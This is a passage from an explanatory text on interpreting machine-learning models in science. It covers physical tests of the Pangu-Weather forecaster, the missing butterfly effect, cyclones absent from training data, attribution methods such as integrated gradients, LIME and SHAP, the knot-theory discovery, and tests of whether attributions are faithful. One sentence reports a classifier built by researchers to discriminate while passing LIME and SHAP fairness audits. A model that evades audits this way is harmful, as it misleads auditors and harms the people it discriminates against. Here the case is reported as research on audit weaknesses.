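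| What they changed | What physics predicts | What Pangu-Weather did |
|---|---|---|
| Heated the air over part of the tropics by 0.1 °C a day | Winds converge along the equator, with rotating flow on either side, and waves travel into higher latitudes | Produced this pattern, with stronger waves in the winter hemisphere |
| Added a trough of low pressure high above the western North Pacific | A storm forms at the surface to the east, and new disturbances develop downstream | Produced both within days, as well as the small "polar lows" that occur there in winter |
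| Lowered the height of one pressure level by 100 metres but left the wind unchanged | Air rushes towards the low, then the Earth's rotation turns it until it flows around the low | Wind reached about 5 metres per second after 1 hour and blew nearly along the contours after 6 |
| Added a weak low to the tropical Atlantic in summer | The low becomes a hurricane only if it is strong enough | Lows weaker than about 5 hectopascals failed to intensify, while stronger ones grew rapidly |

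The disturbances spread gradually in every case, contrary to the original hypothesis. The low-pressure system without wind is the most persuasive test because weather records contain almost nothing like it, so a network that could only repeat familiar sequences would have had little to copy. The timing was also plausible, since the Earth's rotation takes about nine hours to turn a pendulum's plane of swing by 90 degrees at that latitude.

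The agreement is only qualitative, because Hakim and Masanam did not run the same disturbances in a physics-based model. They chose the four tests by judgement, and other tests might have gone worse.

When the hurricane experiment was repeated with no water vapour in the starting conditions, the storm quickly died. In a simulation, a programmer can switch off the heating from condensation by deleting the line of code that adds it. Pangu-Weather has no such line, so the experiment removed the vapour from its input instead. The result shows that the model's storms depend on moisture, but it does not show that the network computes anything equivalent to the release of heat. A completely dry atmosphere is also so unlike the training data that the storm could have died for another reason.

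*Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* calls an account of how a model's inputs relate to its outputs *functional*, and an account of the operations inside the model *mechanistic*. Hakim and Masanam's tests give a functional account of Pangu-Weather. The model may turn the wind correctly because some of its units calculate something like the effect of the Earth's rotation, or because it interpolates between many examples of wind and pressure at each latitude. Both mechanisms would produce the same results in these tests, but they might produce different ones for a planet that rotated twice as fast.

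### The missing butterfly effect

Weather forecasts have a limit that better observations cannot remove. Edward Lorenz showed in 1969 that tiny errors at small scales grow extremely fast and spread to larger scales, until after about two weeks even the largest weather patterns are unpredictable. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect.

The butterfly effect is stronger than ordinary sensitivity to starting conditions. If errors always doubled once a day, making the initial error 1,000 times smaller would extend the forecast by about ten days, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Another thousandfold reduction would add ten more. Under the butterfly effect, smaller errors grow faster, so each such reduction adds less time than the one before.

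Selz and Craig used this difference to test Pangu-Weather. They started several forecasts from slightly different conditions and measured how far the forecasts' winds spread apart:

DKE = var(u) + var(v)

DKE stands for difference kinetic energy, u and v are the eastward and northward winds, and the variance is across the forecasts. When the initial differences were as large as the errors in real forecasts, Pangu-Weather and ICON behaved similarly. The researchers then made the initial differences 1,000 times smaller. In ICON, these differences grew very rapidly within hours, but in Pangu-Weather, DKE increased only about threefold in three days and ended roughly 100,000 times smaller than in ICON. Anyone who relied on Pangu-Weather to study predictability would wrongly conclude that better measurements could extend forecasts without limit.

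Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, repeated the experiment with Pangu-Weather and five newer models. In some of the newer models, small differences grew quickly at first, which seemed to be an improvement. But this growth was spread fairly evenly over the map, whereas in ICON it happened where it was raining, as theory predicts. In two of these newer models, the early growth disappeared when the researchers ran them on a CPU instead of a GPU. The growth came from numerical noise. If the researchers had looked only at a single curve of total error, these models would have seemed to reproduce physics that they did not.

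These experiments used the models as deterministic forecasters. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) instead examined four models that use random noise to generate a range of forecasts. In all four, the largest differences between forecasts gradually moved to larger scales, as they should. The paper reports that the models still struggle to reproduce the rapid early growth of differences at small scales, but the evidence comes mostly from one model, NeuralGCM-ENS. Its differences at about 400 kilometres started more than ten times too small and never reached the right size. In the other three models, differences at that scale started near their maximum size, so they could not grow rapidly. All the forecasts also began on a single date.

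The same experiment revealed a separate fault in the three models that learned everything from data. They had realistic amounts of energy at each scale but did not reproduce the atmosphere's net transfer of energy from smaller to larger motions. NeuralGCM-ENS, which combines a physics-based solver for large-scale flow with a neural network for smaller processes, did reproduce it.

### Changing the training data

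The experiments described so far varied a trained model's inputs. Another approach, which takes more computation, is to vary the training data, retrain the model and see which behaviour changes.

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, used this approach to find out why the butterfly effect was missing. They suspected that the training data leave out the small, fast motions through which tiny errors grow. Nobody has a complete record of the atmosphere to test this on, so they used Lorenz 96, a set of equations that serves as a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. They trained networks with the same architecture on different versions of its output. Some networks received only the slow variables at widely spaced times, as real weather models do, and others received the full output.

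In the networks with complete data, tiny errors grew explosively, much as they do in the original equations. These networks were also about seven times less accurate at forecasting the slow variables. The networks with sparse data forecast well but showed no butterfly effect. Hassanzadeh and colleagues conclude that learned weather models are accurate partly because they learn the average influence of small motions on large ones without the errors that small motions would bring in.

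The team found a similar pattern in the official versions of Pangu-Weather. The 24-hour network gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and had no butterfly effect. The 1-hour network, run continuously, had rapid error growth that resembled the butterfly effect, but it gave useful forecasts for only 2.0 days. This comparison is less clear-cut because the 1-hour network takes 24 times as many steps, which gives its own errors more chances to accumulate. Its fastest error growth also did not always occur where it was raining, and the team does not claim that it has the real butterfly effect. The toy atmosphere provides better evidence because networks with and without the fast variables could take equally short steps, and those without them mostly kept behaving like ordinary weather models.

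The team also trained networks to run weather backwards. This should be nearly impossible because the atmosphere loses information over time, especially at small scales, much as the cup of coffee does when it cools. After an hour of cooling at a rate of 0.1 per minute, only e⁻⁶, or about 0.25%, of the coffee's original difference from room temperature remains. Someone who measured the final temperature 0.1 °C too high and worked backwards would overestimate the starting temperature by about 40 °C. Yet a network trained on ERA5 gave useful estimates for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute this to the same cause, since the missing small motions are those in which errors would grow fastest when time runs backwards.

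### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Forecasters also need to know what a learned model will do with a storm unlike any it has seen. They can test this without waiting for such a storm by removing strong storms from the training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with the weather network FourCastNet in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record.

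The team removed every training sample in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This removed a quarter of the data, including nearly all the hurricanes and typhoons of Categories 3 to 5. For comparison, they trained a second version with a quarter of the samples removed at random but all the strong storms kept, and a third on all the data. They trained each version five times from different random weights, then tested it on 20 Category 5 storms, whose central pressure fell below 970 hectopascals.

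The versions trained on strong storms forecast the intensification fairly well, though they tended to underestimate it. The version trained without them barely went below 980 hectopascals. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in its training data, this version predicted that the storm would weaken. That would have falsely reassured forecasters, with no sign that anything was wrong. Removing data at random did almost no harm, so the shortage of data did not cause the failure.

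Standard tests would not have revealed this failure. All three versions were about equally accurate on global weather, on weaker tropical storms and even on the paths of the strongest ones. Training on strong winter storms outside the tropics didn't prevent the failure, although many had equally low pressure. These storms draw their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, while hurricanes depend on heat from condensation, so the relationship between wind and pressure is different.

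Strong hurricanes in another ocean did help. When the team removed them from the training data for only the North Atlantic or only the western Pacific, the network could still forecast some Category 5 storms there. In the western Pacific, it matched the fully trained version on 3 of 13 storms. Whether an event is unfamiliar to the network therefore depends on whether its training data include similar dynamics from any region, which local records alone may not show.

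Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts obeyed a basic balance of forces around a hurricane:

g · ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + cV

The left side is the inward force from the pressure difference. The right side combines the outward force of circular motion with the effect of the Earth's rotation. Here g is gravity, Z is the height of a pressure surface, r is the distance from the centre, V is the wind speed and c depends on latitude. Within about 200 kilometres of the centre, forecasts from the fully trained version and the one trained without strong storms broke this balance by similar amounts. The fully trained version was therefore better at forecasting a storm's strength but no more physically consistent. Enforcing the balance alone also seems unlikely to fix the failure on unseen storms.

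The experiment covers one network and one kind of extreme. Sun and colleagues expect other learned models to have the same weakness because they learn in much the same way, but testing this would mean retraining much larger networks. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) evaluates three newer models on 178 tropical cyclones. Two operational models beat the leading physics-based ensemble by a larger relative margin near cyclones than over the whole globe. These models' training data still included strong storms, so the result is consistent with Sun and colleagues' finding, but it weakens the case that learned models are poor at severe weather in general.

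Scientists can also run an experiment in the other direction, by choosing an outcome and searching for the conditions that lead to it. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, started with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. They wanted a storm that turned west into the American coast, as Hurricane Sandy had in 2012. Their weather model is differentiable, which means that a computer can calculate how a small change in any starting value would alter the forecast. They used those calculations to adjust the starting conditions step by step:

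x₀ ← x₀ − η · ∂J/∂x₀

Here x₀ is the starting state, J measures how far the forecast is from the chosen outcome and η is the step size. This resembles the training rule for a neural network, except that it changes the input instead of the weights. Small changes sent Fiona along a path like Sandy's, with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's. Hakim and Agrawal found similar alternatives for four other Atlantic hurricanes.

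Emergency planners could use such storms to prepare for disasters that have not happened yet. But a search for an extreme outcome can also find inputs that produce it only because of the model's mistakes, much as Google's altered noise produced images of dumbbells with arms attached. Running a physics-based model from the same altered conditions would help show whether the storm could happen.

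## Working out which inputs drove a prediction

Hakim and Agrawal redirected Hurricane Fiona in their model's forecast by calculating how each starting value affected the result. Similar calculations can help explain a prediction a model has already made. An attribution is a set of scores for how much each input contributed to one output. A doctor could use an attribution to see which test results led a network to its diagnosis.

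The main methods can disagree because they define an input's contribution differently. For example, the function used earlier to illustrate Sobol indices, f = 2a + b + 3ab, outputs 6 when a = b = 1. Of this, 2 comes from a alone and 1 from b alone. The remaining 3 depends on both inputs, and the function doesn't determine how to divide it between them.

### Gradients

A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay the same:

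∂f/∂a = 2 + 3b = 5

∂f/∂b = 1 + 3a = 4

If the gradient of the output with respect to an input a is 5, raising a from 1 to 1.01 raises the output by about 0.05. For a neural network, one forward pass and one backward pass give the gradients for every input, whether there are ten or ten million. This efficiency matters in work like Hakim and Agrawal's 2026 study, because a weather model has starting values for every point on its grid, and changing them one at a time would take a separate forecast for each.

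Multiplying each gradient by its input does not divide the output among the inputs. Here the products are 5 and 4, which add up to 9 instead of 6 because the interaction is counted twice. A gradient can also be zero for an input that mattered. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though increasing x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. Similarly, a patient taking twice the fully effective dose of a drug would gain nothing from slightly more, but the drug is still responsible for the effect.

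### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues avoid this problem by averaging the gradient over a whole route instead of measuring it at one point. They choose a baseline x′, which is a reference input such as a black image, and move in a straight line from there to the actual input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The integral is the average gradient as α goes from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the input). The baseline here is a = b = −1, where f is 0. As both inputs rise together to 1, the gradient for a goes from −1 to 5, averaging 2. Since a changes by 2, its score is 4. The gradient for b goes from −2 to 4, averaging 1, so b scores 2.

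The two scores add up to 6, the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the baseline. This property, called completeness, always holds for integrated gradients. Completeness gives the size and sign of the scores a meaning, as *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out, so a score of 4 represents four units of output.

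A computer approximates the integral with a sum over small steps, each of which needs a gradient. Sundararajan and colleagues usually found 20 to 300 steps enough, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation network. Completeness provides a check on whether there are enough steps, because the scores should add up to the change in the model's output, which is 6 in the example. With their summing rule, 20 steps give scores of 4.3 and 2.3, a total that is 10% too high, and 300 steps give 4.02 and 2.02.

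They also used the method on a network that predicted whether a molecule would act on a biological target. Several atoms in the same molecule received identical scores despite being bonded to different atoms, which a chemist would not expect. The team traced this to the network's design, which did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms, so atoms of the same element with the same number of each type of bond contributed identically. The scores helped the team find this fault in the model but revealed nothing new about chemistry.

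### LIME

Gradients require access to the inside of a model. LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, needs only the ability to run it. The method makes many variations on one input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple surrogate to the results. It chooses the surrogate g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here z is a variation, π(z) gives more weight to variations closer to the original, and Ω(g) penalizes complexity. The surrogate is usually a linear model with few terms, and its slopes are the scores. For an image, the variations might have some patches greyed out.

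If a = 1 + u and b = 1 + v, the example function becomes 6 + 5u + 4v + 3uv. When u and v are tiny, the last term is negligible, and LIME gives slopes of 5 and 4, the same as the gradients. A wider neighbourhood can give different slopes. Suppose a scientist samples a and b evenly between 1 − h and 1, because neither can exceed 1, and weights the samples equally. The slopes are then 5 − 1.5h and 4 − 1.5h. For h = 0.1, they are 4.85 and 3.85. For h = 2, which covers the whole range from −1 to 1, they are 2 and 1.

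LIME runs the model once for each variation, often hundreds or thousands of times in total. Sundararajan and colleagues object that this takes a lot of computation for images, which have many pixels, and that the neighbourhood may lie entirely within a flat part of the function. The scientist also has to choose the neighbourhood's size. A narrow neighbourhood gives an accurate description of a small region, but widening it may mean fitting a straight line to a curve.

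### Shapley values and SHAP

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a team's earnings among its members. Suppose the members join one at a time, and each receives the amount by which the earnings rise on joining. The result depends on the order, so Shapley averaged over every possible order. To explain a prediction, the inputs take the place of the members:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

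The sum runs over every set S of inputs that does not include i. The number of inputs is d, and v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S are known. The second bracket is the change in output when input i is added to S, and the first is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

Two inputs can be added in only two orders. The table shows how much each input adds to the prediction when the missing inputs take their average value of 0, and when they take the value −1.

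| Order | a, from average | b, from average | a, from −1 | b, from −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a joins first | 2 | 4 | −2 | 8 |
| b joins first | 5 | 1 | 10 | −4 |
| Shapley value | 3.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 2 |

Both pairs of Shapley values add up to 6. The pair calculated from the baseline of −1 matches the integrated gradients because both methods split this interaction equally. The two methods can differ on other functions. For example, a plant's growth might depend on the scarcer of two nutrients, f = min(x₁, x₂), with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. From a baseline of zero, integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁, while Shapley values give each nutrient half because neither produces any growth without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

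Shapley's rule has a strong mathematical justification. It is the only one that meets four conditions:

- The scores add up to the total.
- Inputs that always make the same contribution get the same score.
- An input that never changes anything gets zero.
- If two games are added together, each input's scores add too.

These conditions determine the formula only after someone has chosen v, and they do not define what it means for an input to be missing.

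Calculating exact Shapley values for d inputs requires 2ᵈ combinations of inputs, more than a million for 20 inputs. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, consider the exact calculation generally infeasible beyond 20 inputs. Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko approximated the values using random orderings of the inputs before Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee brought several methods together under the name SHAP in 2017. Each ordering takes about d runs of the model, and halving the error takes four times as many orderings.

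One version, KernelSHAP, is a form of LIME in which the variations switch inputs on or off and the weights are

π(z) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, k) · k · (d − k) ]

where k is the number of inputs switched on and C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose them. The surrogate must also match the model exactly when all the inputs are on and when all are off. In the example, with zero as the missing value, its two scores have to add up to 6. They should also be as close as possible to 2, the output with only a on, and 1, the output with only b on. The best compromise is 3.5 and 2.5, which misses each target by 1.5. So LIME can produce either the gradients or the Shapley values, depending on the variations and weights.

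For models made of decision trees, TreeSHAP calculates exact values much faster, because a tree's branches already show which inputs affect each prediction. Its running time grows as T · L · D², where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves (end points) and D the depth.

### Choosing what to compare with

The three pairs of scores in the example measure different things:

| Scores for a and b | Method | Question |
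|---|---|---|
| 5 and 4 | Gradients, or LIME very close to the input | How fast would the output rise if one input rose slightly? |
| 3.5 and 2.5 | Shapley values against the average input | How much did each input contribute to the output being 6 when the average is 0? |
| 4 and 2 | Shapley values or integrated gradients against (−1, −1) | How much did each input contribute to the difference between this case and one where both are −1? |

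An engineer deciding which setting to adjust would want the gradients. A doctor asking why a patient's predicted risk is high has to decide whether to compare the patient with others at the hospital or with a healthy person of the same age, because each comparison needs its own baseline.

Even with the right baseline, a single score can hide the fact that an input sometimes raises the output and sometimes lowers it. From the baseline of −1, raising a lowers the output by 2 if b is still at the baseline, but increases it by 10 if b has already been raised. The score of 4 is the average of these two effects, so it doesn't mean that a always raises the output.

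For image networks, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image as the baseline, because it contains no objects and the network's score for it is near zero. But integrated gradients multiply by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so a pixel that is already black always gets an attribution score of zero, even if its darkness helped the network recognise something. Alternatives include a blurred copy of the image and an average over many baselines drawn from the training data. Sarpong and Commey want researchers to report their choice of baseline along with the attribution scores. They also argue that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only if both methods use the same choices.

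Correlated inputs make the choice harder. Suppose a and b are always equal in the data and range evenly from −1 to 1. The average output is then 1, so there are 5 units to explain when the output is 6. The interventional approach fills in a missing input with values drawn from the data, regardless of the known input, and gives scores of 3 and 2. The conditional approach uses only values that occur together with the known input. If a is 1, b must also be 1, and the same holds in reverse, so each input gets a score of 2.5.

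Sarpong and Commey describe a dispute over whether the interventional or the conditional approach is better. Dominik Janzing and colleagues favour the interventional approach for most purposes because the conditional one treats association as causation. If the model were 2a, for example, the conditional approach would still give half the credit to b, which the model does not use. Kjersti Aas and colleagues object that the interventional approach runs the model on combinations that never occur, such as a = 1 with b = −1, where its output may be meaningless. A scientist who wants to know what the model uses has more reason to choose the interventional approach, but she should check whether the combinations it creates are realistic. Neither approach shows what would happen in nature if someone changed a.

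### Sharing out a simulation's variance

In 2014 the statistician Art Owen used Shapley values to study which inputs cause the spread in a simulation's output. He took the variance that a set of inputs explains as the value of that set:

v(S) = Var(E[f | x_S]) / Var(f)

Here x_S stands for the inputs in S. For the example function, with the same ranges as before, v is 0.5 for a alone and 0.125 for b alone, which are their Sobol indices, and 1 for both together. The Shapley values are

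φ_a = ½ · 0.5 + ½ · (1 − 0.125) = 0.6875

φ_b = ½ · 0.125 + ½ · (1 − 0.5) = 0.3125

Owen's share for each input is its own Sobol index plus half of the interaction's 0.375. When inputs are independent, an input's share always falls between its own index and its total index, which are 0.5 and 0.875 for a. The shares always add up to 1, unlike the total indices. If the inputs are correlated, though, an input that the simulation doesn't use can get a positive share, as it can under the conditional approach.

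Owen's shares and SHAP use the same formula with a different v, and both work whether people wrote the model's equations or an algorithm fitted its weights. A climate scientist could apply SHAP to one run of a simulation, and a biologist could divide the variance of a neural network's output. SAGE is a version for learned models in which v measures how well the model predicts from only some of the inputs. The results must still be interpreted differently. Owen's shares attribute about 69% of the spread over the whole range to input *a*, while the Shapley values against the average attribute 3.5 of the 6 units, or about 58%, to it at one point.

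### How attribution helped to find a theorem about knots

The best-known use of attribution in mathematics is the work on the knot theorem that Duede discusses. *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (Davies, Veličković and colleagues, 2021) describes how researchers at DeepMind worked on it with the mathematicians András Juhász and Marc Lackenby. Their network, which had three hidden layers of 300 units, predicted a knot's signature from about a dozen geometric measurements. It missed the exact value for 22% of new knots, but never by more than 2.

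To find out which measurements mattered, the team gave each one a score:

rᵢ = (1/N) Σ |∂L/∂xᵢ|

L is the network's error on one knot, and the sum runs over all N knots in the dataset. The score is the average size of the gradient, so it describes the network's sensitivity across many knots and does not explain a single prediction. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* calls the first kind of interpretation global and the second local. The scores ignore the sign of each gradient, so they do not show whether a measurement raises or lowers the signature. The size of a gradient depends on the units of its input, but the team had already put all the measurements on comparable scales.

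Three quantities stood out in ten retrainings, and all three describe a tube around the knot. In the geometry of the surrounding space, the tube's surface unrolls into a flat parallelogram. One side, λ, runs once along the knot, and the other, μ, runs once around the tube. By convention, λ is a real number and μ is complex, so the three quantities are λ and the real and imaginary parts of μ. A new network given only these three predicted the signature as well as the original did.

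The mathematicians then combined them into the natural slope:

slope(K) = Re(λ/μ) = λ · Re(μ) / |μ|²

The slope measures how far the parallelogram is from being a rectangle. A linear model that used only the slope was also right 78% of the time, so the slope contained all the information about the signature that the network had found. The signature was usually about half the slope. For example, one knot with 12 crossings has a slope of −18.6 and a signature of −8.

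The team's first conjecture was that the gap between the slope and twice the signature could grow no faster than the volume of the space around the knot:

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c₁ · vol(K) + c₂

Several large datasets supported this rule. The mathematicians then built about 36,000 unusual knots by braiding strands together in repeated patterns, and found some that broke it. Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021), in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*, later proved that the rule fails whatever constants are chosen. Each full twist added to three strands of a suitable knot increases the gap by about 1, while the volume stays below a fixed limit. With enough twists, the gap exceeds any bound based on volume alone.

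They eventually proved a theorem with the bound c · vol(K) · inj(K)⁻³ instead, where inj(K), the injectivity radius, measures how narrow the space gets. Heavy twisting makes the space very narrow, so this bound can grow along with the gap. The largest c that any of their examples required was 0.234, and they suspect that 0.3 is enough for every knot.

The proof first divides the space around the knot into tetrahedra and shows that their number is at most a constant times vol(K) · inj(K)⁻³. It then constructs, within this structure, a surface whose edge is the knot. The surface's complexity has the same kind of limit, and the surface winds around the knot a number of times close to the natural slope. An older theorem by Cameron Gordon and Richard Litherland gives the signature from any such surface. The winding at the edge contributes roughly half the slope, and the surface's complexity limits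 the rest. The same paper also proves a version that replaces the injectivity radius with corrections for certain short loops in the space.

DeepMind (2021) wrote that with attribution "we guided Professor Lackenby to discover a new quantity". The computer scientist Ernest Davis thinks such descriptions exaggerate. In *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (2021), he points out that people chose the measurements, invented the slope, made the conjectures, looked for counterexamples and wrote the proof. Machine learning only showed that a relationship existed and that three measurements captured most of it. He adds that with so few inputs and millions of knots, conventional statistics would probably have been enough.

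The details mostly support Davis. There are only 220 ways to choose three of the dozen measurements, and each network took at most several hours to train on one machine. As Duede noted, the team could have found the important measurements by trying combinations. But Davis may slightly understate how useful attribution was. The injectivity radius and the short loops, which the mathematicians needed for the two theorems, also had higher attribution scores. Davies and colleagues note this but do not say whether the scores led the mathematicians to these measurements.

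Attribution contributed more to the other result in the same project. It concerned a 40-year-old conjecture that a certain polynomial can be calculated from a network of points and lines called a Bruhat interval, which can have more than 360,000 points. After training a neural network to predict the polynomial, the team used gradients to find the points that most affected its error. Lines of one type kept appearing among these points, although the neural network had no labels for the types. This unexpected pattern led the mathematicians to a way of splitting the interval into two parts, and they proved that at least one such split always gives the polynomial. Davis accepts that ordinary statistics would not have worked here, because there were too many inputs and their relationship to the polynomial was too complex.

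## Testing whether an attribution is true of the model

The mathematicians who studied knots could prove a theorem about the slope, so they did not have to trust the attribution that led them to it. A doctor or climate scientist usually has no such proof, and so needs to know whether the scores are faithful, meaning that they agree with what the model computes.

An attribution's plausibility is poor evidence that it is true of the model. If a network labels a photograph "cat" and the attribution highlights the ears, people may approve because they would look at the ears too. But the network may have relied on something else, as Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021) point out in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*. People may also reject an attribution that is true of the model. If a network diagnoses pneumonia from a hospital's watermark on the X-ray, a faithful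 attribution would highlight the watermark, and a doctor who expected the lungs to be highlighted might wrongly reject it.

Researchers have not agreed on how to measure faithfulness. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, cite a review that found more than 400 metrics for evaluating explanations, and report that many widely used ones are unreliable. Some metrics are too easy to pass. One checks whether the scores add up to the change in the model's output, but Sarpong and Commey note that methods with the completeness property, such as integrated gradients, pass it automatically. A scientist will learn more from several tests that can each expose a particular fault, starting with the easiest to run.

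### Randomising the network

If an attribution depends on what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). First, they replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output back to the input, and recomputed the attribution after each step. Second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it memorised more than 95% of them. This network could only guess the labels of new images, so its attributions should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

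Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests, as did Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a late layer to highlight broad regions of an image. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it calculates gradients back through the network, gave almost the same picture even when every weight was random. Its pictures looked like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that finds outlines without any training. They can seem convincing because people expect the evidence for a bird, for example, to be at its outline.

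Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. Randomising the weights scrambled the signs of the scores, but the shape of the bird remained visible. A linear model with four pixels and a black baseline shows how this can happen, because each score is then the pixel's brightness multiplied by its weight:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Trained weight | 3 | −2 | 2 | −1 |
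| Score | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Random weight | −1 | 4 | −2 | 1 |
| Score | 0 | 0 | −2 | 1 |

A picture that shows only the size of each score would look identical for the two sets of weights, although every non-zero score has changed sign. Scientists should therefore compare the signed scores numerically instead of by eye.

Even a failed test needs careful interpretation. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the results depend on the data and the task. In its experiments on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation passed because it highlighted that object. If an image contains only one object, a trained network and a random one may both produce scores that follow the object's shape.

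Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new type of image network and finds that the attributions change considerably when the weights are randomized. This shows that the attributions depend on the weights, but not that they are correct. A method that gave every input a score of the right size but the wrong sign would also pass.

### Deleting the highest-ranked inputs

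If an attribution ranks the inputs correctly, deleting the top inputs should change the output more than deleting others. Sarpong and Commey describe two versions of this test. Comprehensiveness is how much the output drops without the top inputs, and sufficiency is how much it drops with only those inputs. Suppose a model predicts a risk of 0.9 for a patient, 0.3 without the top three inputs, and 0.8 with only those three. Comprehensiveness is then 0.6 and sufficiency is 0.1. A faithful ranking should give a high comprehensiveness and a low sufficiency. The scientist should also delete three inputs at random, because a fragile model's output may change just as much whichever inputs she removes.

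The knot researchers ran something like a sufficiency test when they trained a new network on just three measurements and it was as accurate as the original. This showed that the three measurements contained enough information to match the original's accuracy. Because the researchers had trained a new network, the result did not prove that the original had used only those three.

Deleting inputs one at a time can miss those that duplicate each other. If a network recognises a cat by either its ears or its whiskers, removing one may have no effect, while removing both changes the answer. Deletion also only compares rankings with each other. Mamalakis and colleagues point out that the method whose top inputs cause the steepest drop may still have missed inputs that would cause a steeper one.

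A more serious problem is that deletion can create inputs unlike anything in the training data. Watson (2022), in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, gives an example from Hooker and Mentch. To measure how much a medical model relies on pregnancy, an analyst might shuffle pregnancy status among the patients, which creates records of pregnant men. If the model makes mistakes on these records, pregnancy will seem important even if it is unrelated to the outcome.

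Watson describes how Slack and colleagues exploited this weakness to build a racist classifier that passed fairness audits by LIME and SHAP. Both methods test a model on artificial combinations of inputs, so the classifier could give unbiased results on those while discriminating against real people.

One solution is to train the model on examples with missing inputs, so that deleting an input no longer produces something unfamiliar. Hesse and colleagues did this with FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds with parts such as beaks, wings and tails, by including birds with missing parts in the training images. This approach doesn't help scientists studying a model that somebody else has already trained.

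### Synthetic data with known contributions

Deletion tests have no answer key. Mamalakis and colleagues made one by inventing a climate. They generated a million maps of sea-surface temperature, each with 458 grid points and realistic correlations between places, and used a formula to turn each map into a value for a region's climate:

F(x) = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + … + C₄₅₈(x₄₅₈)

Here xᵢ is how far the temperature at point i is from average. Each Cᵢ is a line with several bends that equals zero when the temperature is average. Because the formula only adds these terms, point i's contribution relative to an average ocean is exactly Cᵢ(xᵢ).

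The team trained a neural network on 900,000 of the maps. It explained just over 99% of the variation in the other 100,000, compared with 65% for linear regression. The team then measured how closely each method's scores matched the true contributions:

| Method | Average correlation with the truth |
|---|---|
| Gradients | About 0 |
| Gradients averaged over noisy copies of the input | About 0 |
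| Gradient times input | About 0.8 |
| Integrated gradients | About 0.8 |
| Occlusion (setting one input at a time to zero) | About 0.8 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, basic rule | About 0.8 |

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output and divides it among the units in each earlier layer until it reaches the inputs.

Gradients did badly because they measure how sensitive the output is to each input, rather than how much each input contributed to it. For example, a colder-than-average patch of sea can lower the output even if its gradient is positive.

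The benchmark also exposed a fault in another version of layer-wise relevance propagation that uses only positive signals within the network. This version gave every contribution the same sign as the prediction. In one case, it marked the whole Atlantic as raising the output when the Atlantic was lowering it. Real data would not have included a true map to check this against.

Occlusion would recover every contribution perfectly if applied to the formula itself, so its shortfall at 0.8 must come from the network. The network predicted almost perfectly but must have divided the contributions differently from the formula. It could do this because neighbouring temperatures tend to rise and fall together, so shifting weight from one point to the next barely reduces accuracy. The score therefore depends both on whether the network learned the formula and on whether the attribution is true of the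 network. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), which reports a similar benchmark with images of circles and squares, also warns that a network only approximates the function behind the data.

FunnyBirds measures how much each part of a bird matters to the network by removing that part and recording how much the output changes. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the approach to silhouettes, time series and tables of numbers. They tested nine popular attribution methods and reported significant limitations. Their time-series classifier was not very accurate, but this does not undermine the test, because an attribution can be faithful to an inaccurate model.

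However, their answer key favours one definition of a contribution. For the earlier function f = 2a + b + 3ab, with a = b = 1 and an average of zero for each input, removing one input at a time gives contributions of 5 and 4. The Shapley values are 3.5 and 2.5, so the benchmark would count the Shapley values as partly wrong even though they are correct under a different definition. Such differences do not appear in the invented climate because its formula has no interactions.

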